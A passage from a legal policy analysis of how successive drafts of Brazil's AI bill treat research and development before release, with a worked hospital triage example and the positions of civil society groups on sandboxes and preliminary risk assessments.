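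Gomes's June text contains that condition word for word, but not the extension ITS Rio wanted. The work still had to stay off the market and now also needed an exclusively scientific purpose, which made the exclusion narrower. A company developing a product for sale could hardly meet the new condition, because its purpose was commercial from the start.

On 28 November, Gomes partly accepted Amendment 78, by Senator Marcos Rogério, and Amendment 94, by Senator Laércio Oliveira. He removed the reference to a scientific purpose and excluded from the law all research, testing and development before market release or entry into service, "except testing in real conditions". Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act contains a very similar exclusion, with the same exception for real-world testing.

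The new version was badly drafted. Right after the exception, it added that consumer, data protection, environmental and copyright law would apply "when" someone tested in real conditions. A lawyer could have argued that those laws did not apply to laboratory work, and that a test on the public had to follow them but not the AI law itself.

Senator Efraim Filho raised the first of these problems in Amendment 190, arguing that exempting part of the work from the listed laws would be flagrantly unconstitutional. Gomes accepted the amendment on 3 December, so the listed laws now apply to all the excluded work. The exception for testing in real conditions remains, and is clearer because a separate phrase at the end now requires such testing to follow "this Law".

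The list of laws in the April draft included the consumer protection code and the LGPD. Gomes added the national environmental policy law in June and the copyright law in November. Copyright matters here because developers copy books, pictures and music when they train a model, usually long before they release it. The clause introduces the list with "in particular", so other laws, such as the rules on medical devices, also continue to apply.

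The LGPD gives people less protection against universities than against companies, because only its rules on the legal grounds for using personal data apply to purely academic work.

### What was new on 28 November

Gomes presented the changes to the committee that day in a speech that the Senado Federal transcribed. He called the wider exceptions one of the most marked changes in the text. He said the new version excluded from its scope both private, non-economic use and research and development before commercial release. He wanted individuals and companies to explore AI without an excessive regulatory burden.

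The June text already had both exclusions, although someone who heard only the speech might have thought they were new. The main change for research was that companies could now use the exclusion while building something to sell. University researchers lost some freedom. The June text had no exception for testing in real conditions, so a team with a purely scientific purpose could have tried its system on the public and stayed outside the law.

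| Activity | June text | 3 December text |
|---|---|---|
| A university trains a medical model for a study | Excluded | Excluded |
| A company trains a medical model that it plans to sell | Covered | Excluded |
| A university tries its model on live patients for a study | Excluded | Covered |
| A company tries its model on live patients | Covered | Covered |
| A university gives its finished model to other researchers | Unclear | Covered |

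Companies may also have gained less than the speech suggested. The June text required the preliminary assessment only before release or use, so it would not have delayed early development. But the November change made it much harder for a regulator to step in during that period.

### A hospital triage model, stage by stage

Suppose a start-up wants to sell hospitals a model that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and trains it on records of past visits. If nurses in those records rated women's chest pain as less urgent than men's, the model will probably learn to do the same. The LGPD would apply during training but the AI bill would not, so the bill would not require the start-up to look for this problem at that stage.

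The start-up then tests the model on another 20,000 old records and compares its rankings with what happened to the patients. The bill still excludes this work. The patients went home long ago, so a wrong ranking cannot delay anyone's treatment.

The next step is a silent trial, in which the model ranks real patients as they arrive but the staff never see the results. Article 4 does not define "testing in real conditions", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers such a trial. The setting is real, but the model does not affect anyone's treatment. The EU AI Act defines its equivalent term as temporary testing outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, which would probably include a silent trial. A Brazilian court could follow that definition or decide that a test counts only if it can affect people.

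The law clearly begins to apply when nurses see the rankings and use them to decide who goes first. Patients then have the basic rights that apply at every level of risk. The model would probably also count as high-risk, since a mistake could seriously damage someone's health. If so, a woman with chest pain who waited too long because the model ranked her too low could ask for an explanation and a human review, whether this happened during the pilot or after the sale.

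Article 4 defines placing a system on the market as first making it available to users, whether for payment or free of charge. A start-up that gives a hospital a free copy for the pilot may therefore have placed it on the market already, and the law applies to the pilot whether or not the hospital pays for its copy.

A hospital could also build its own model and never offer it to anyone else. In November, Gomes added the words "put into service" to the clause, apparently to cover this case. The exclusion ends once the hospital uses the model in its normal work, even though nobody has sold anything.

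Article 4 does not define "put into service" either, which could matter for AI companies whose own staff use a model for months before its public release. In the EU AI Act, the equivalent term includes a developer's first use of a system for its own purposes. If Brazilian regulators read the phrase the same way, the exclusion would end when staff began using the model for real work. On a narrower reading, the law would not apply to the company's internal use, however long it continued.

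### Can the bill ban development that it also excludes?

In June, Article 13 banned the implementation and use of excessive-risk systems, but not their development. Gomes's text of 28 November added "development" to the ban, but it also excluded most development from the law.

Gomes's reasons are hard to reconcile. On 28 November, he rejected Amendments 137 and 141, by Senator Izalci Lucas, which would have stopped provisions of the bill from applying to the design, development and adoption of AI. He said that applying the law to every phase was the result of a delicate and necessary balance. But in the document in which he rejected them, he also listed the exclusion of testing and development "in a broad and general way" among his main improvements, because the law was primarily meant to regulate use.

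Article 13 bans programs that estimate, from people's personality traits, how likely they are to commit a crime. A company could still train such a program in its own offices, because Article 1(c) exempts that work from the whole law, including the ban. If a police station then tried the program on real suspects, the ban would apply, even if the company had sold nothing.

After release, the word "development" makes it easier to hold the company responsible as well as the police, and it should stop the company from continuing to improve a banned program that is already in use. But it cannot stop the project before the program leaves the laboratory, even though most people would expect a ban on development to do that.

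A reasonable argument for this result is that a researcher who wants to show that crime prediction discriminates against Black Brazilians may have to build a crime prediction program to test it. But someone can steal or leak a finished model, and the regulator would have had no power under this law to prevent its creation. Other laws would have to deal with the worst cases, such as a model trained to produce sexual images of children.

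A narrower exclusion could protect the researcher but not the company. For example, Article 1(c) could cover excessive-risk systems only when the developer was building them solely to study their dangers. Gomes's text makes no such distinction.

### Who needs room to experiment?

ITS Rio argued for a wider exclusion by pointing to links between universities and business and to the position of small firms. It cited an estimate from the EU's impact analysis that high-risk uses absorb 4–5% of the available investment. Large companies can spread such costs over many products. ITS Rio feared that successful start-ups would sell themselves to those companies and that some university projects would never begin.

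ITS Rio also wanted more regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a new system for a limited time under conditions set by an authority. The April draft said authorities "may" authorise them. ITS Rio wanted to oblige authorities to promote them, fund at least one and give small firms priority access. Sandboxes became more important once Gomes wrote the exception for testing in real conditions, because the triage start-up needs a lawful way to run its pilot. Under his definition, a sandbox has a simplified procedure but fixed criteria and limits.

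The final clause gives start-ups much of the freedom that ITS Rio sought, since they have no duties under this law until they test a system in real conditions, release it or put it into service. But it does not give scientists the exemption for released research that ITS Rio also wanted. Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed a similar exemption in Amendment 174, which would have excluded AI developed specifically for scientific research. Gomes rejected the amendment because he thought Article 1(c) was already broad enough for scientific work.

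That answer works only for research before release. Suppose a university trains a model to recognise frog species from sound recordings and shares it with biologists elsewhere. The law applies because the university has made the model available to users, though its duties would be light because identifying frogs is not high-risk. The EU AI Act separately exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The EU has both this exemption and a rule on work before release, whereas Gomes replaced a clause that resembled the first with one that resembled the second.

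The opposite concern is that a system may hurt people before its release. The exception for real conditions addresses the most obvious danger, that a company will use patients or job applicants as test subjects. But in practice the developer decides when a test counts as "real", and Article 1(c) does not require the developer to tell a regulator. If the triage start-up wrongly believed that its pilot was still research, the authorities might learn of the mistake only after a patient complained.

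### The dispute over the preliminary assessment

A compulsory preliminary assessment would make that mistake less likely, because the start-up would have to consider the model's risks before using it on patients. Gomes made the assessment voluntary on 28 November by accepting the part of an amendment by Senator Mara Gabrilli that turned it into good practice. But he rejected another amendment that would have deleted the assessment, saying that it was important for classifying risk. On 3 December, he defended the looser rules as an incentive to economic freedom.

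Companies still have reasons to carry out the assessment. Under Article 12, it may count in their favour when penalties are set and bring priority treatment in later conformity checks. Regulators can also demand an assessment, reclassify a system or order a full algorithmic impact assessment, but in practice they can use these powers only if they know the system exists.

In 2025, a coalition of more than 50 civil society organisations asked the Chamber of Deputies to make the assessment compulsory again. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, a briefing for the Chamber's committee on the bill, responds to the objection that this would hold back innovation. It argues that a compulsory assessment would not affect innovation at all, because the law excludes research and development before release.

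The argument is largely right about timing, since a start-up training its model on old records would have nothing to assess until it wanted to use the model. But "at all" is too strong. The briefing quotes Article 1(c) only up to "put into service" and leaves out the requirement that testing in real conditions follow the law. Since Article 12 refers to a system's "use" as well as its release, the start-up would probably need an assessment before its hospital pilot. The prospect of later costs can also influence which projects investors fund.

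These burdens should be modest, because the assessment is simple and the coalition would let regulators reduce or waive it for small companies and start-ups. A short check before a pilot is also a small burden compared with the risk of ranking emergency patients wrongly, so the coalition has a good case even without claiming that innovation would be unaffected.

For high-risk systems, however, Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants small firms to meet the same requirements as large ones. It fears that large companies would otherwise avoid the legal duties by leaving risky development to start-ups and buying them later. ITS Rio also worried about large companies buying start-ups, but it thought heavy duties would cause the sales. Both effects are plausible, and neither document has Brazilian figures to show which would be larger.

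The coalition also asked the Chamber to delete the words "with the purpose of" from Article 13, so that a company could not escape a ban by saying it had intended something else. The deletion would strengthen the bans on released systems, but they would still not cover systems in the laboratory, which Article 1(c) excludes.

### Storage services and open formats

Article 1(d), which excludes data storage and transport, was not in the June text but appeared in the substitute of 28 November, although Gomes did not include it in his list of main changes. The exclusion would not literally cover a company that rents out processors for training models, because computing power is neither storage nor transport. This probably matters little, since a company that only rents out machines does not obviously fit the bill's definitions of developer, distributor or deployer.

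Article 1 also requires the SIA, the bill's network of regulators, to create simplified rules for "open and free standards and formats", except high-risk ones. These formats would still be subject to some duties. Gomes rejected Amendment 174, which would have excluded them from the law unless they were high-risk.

Gomes had already widened access to the simplified rules on 28 November by dropping a restriction from his June text, which had also withheld them from anything subject to the bill's section on general-purpose and generative AI. The developer of an openly available image generator could therefore ask for lighter duties. It is unclear whether the SIA would have to agree, because the phrase "standards and formats" more naturally describes things like file types than trained models.

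The high-risk exception is also hard to apply to open models. People can use the same language model to write poems or rank job applicants, and its developer may not know which they will choose. A law could give the developer lighter duties and still hold an employer who used the model for hiring to the full high-risk rules. But a developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it, which is a reason for more care before release.

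Simplified rules can also apply to projects that encourage innovation and research in industry, and to projects "of public interest" or in line with national industrial and science policy. Gomes attached the high-risk exception only to open formats, so it doesn't cover these projects. If the triage start-up ran its pilot in a public hospital, it could argue that the project was in the public interest and ask for lighter duties, even though the model was high-risk and nurses were already using it on patients.
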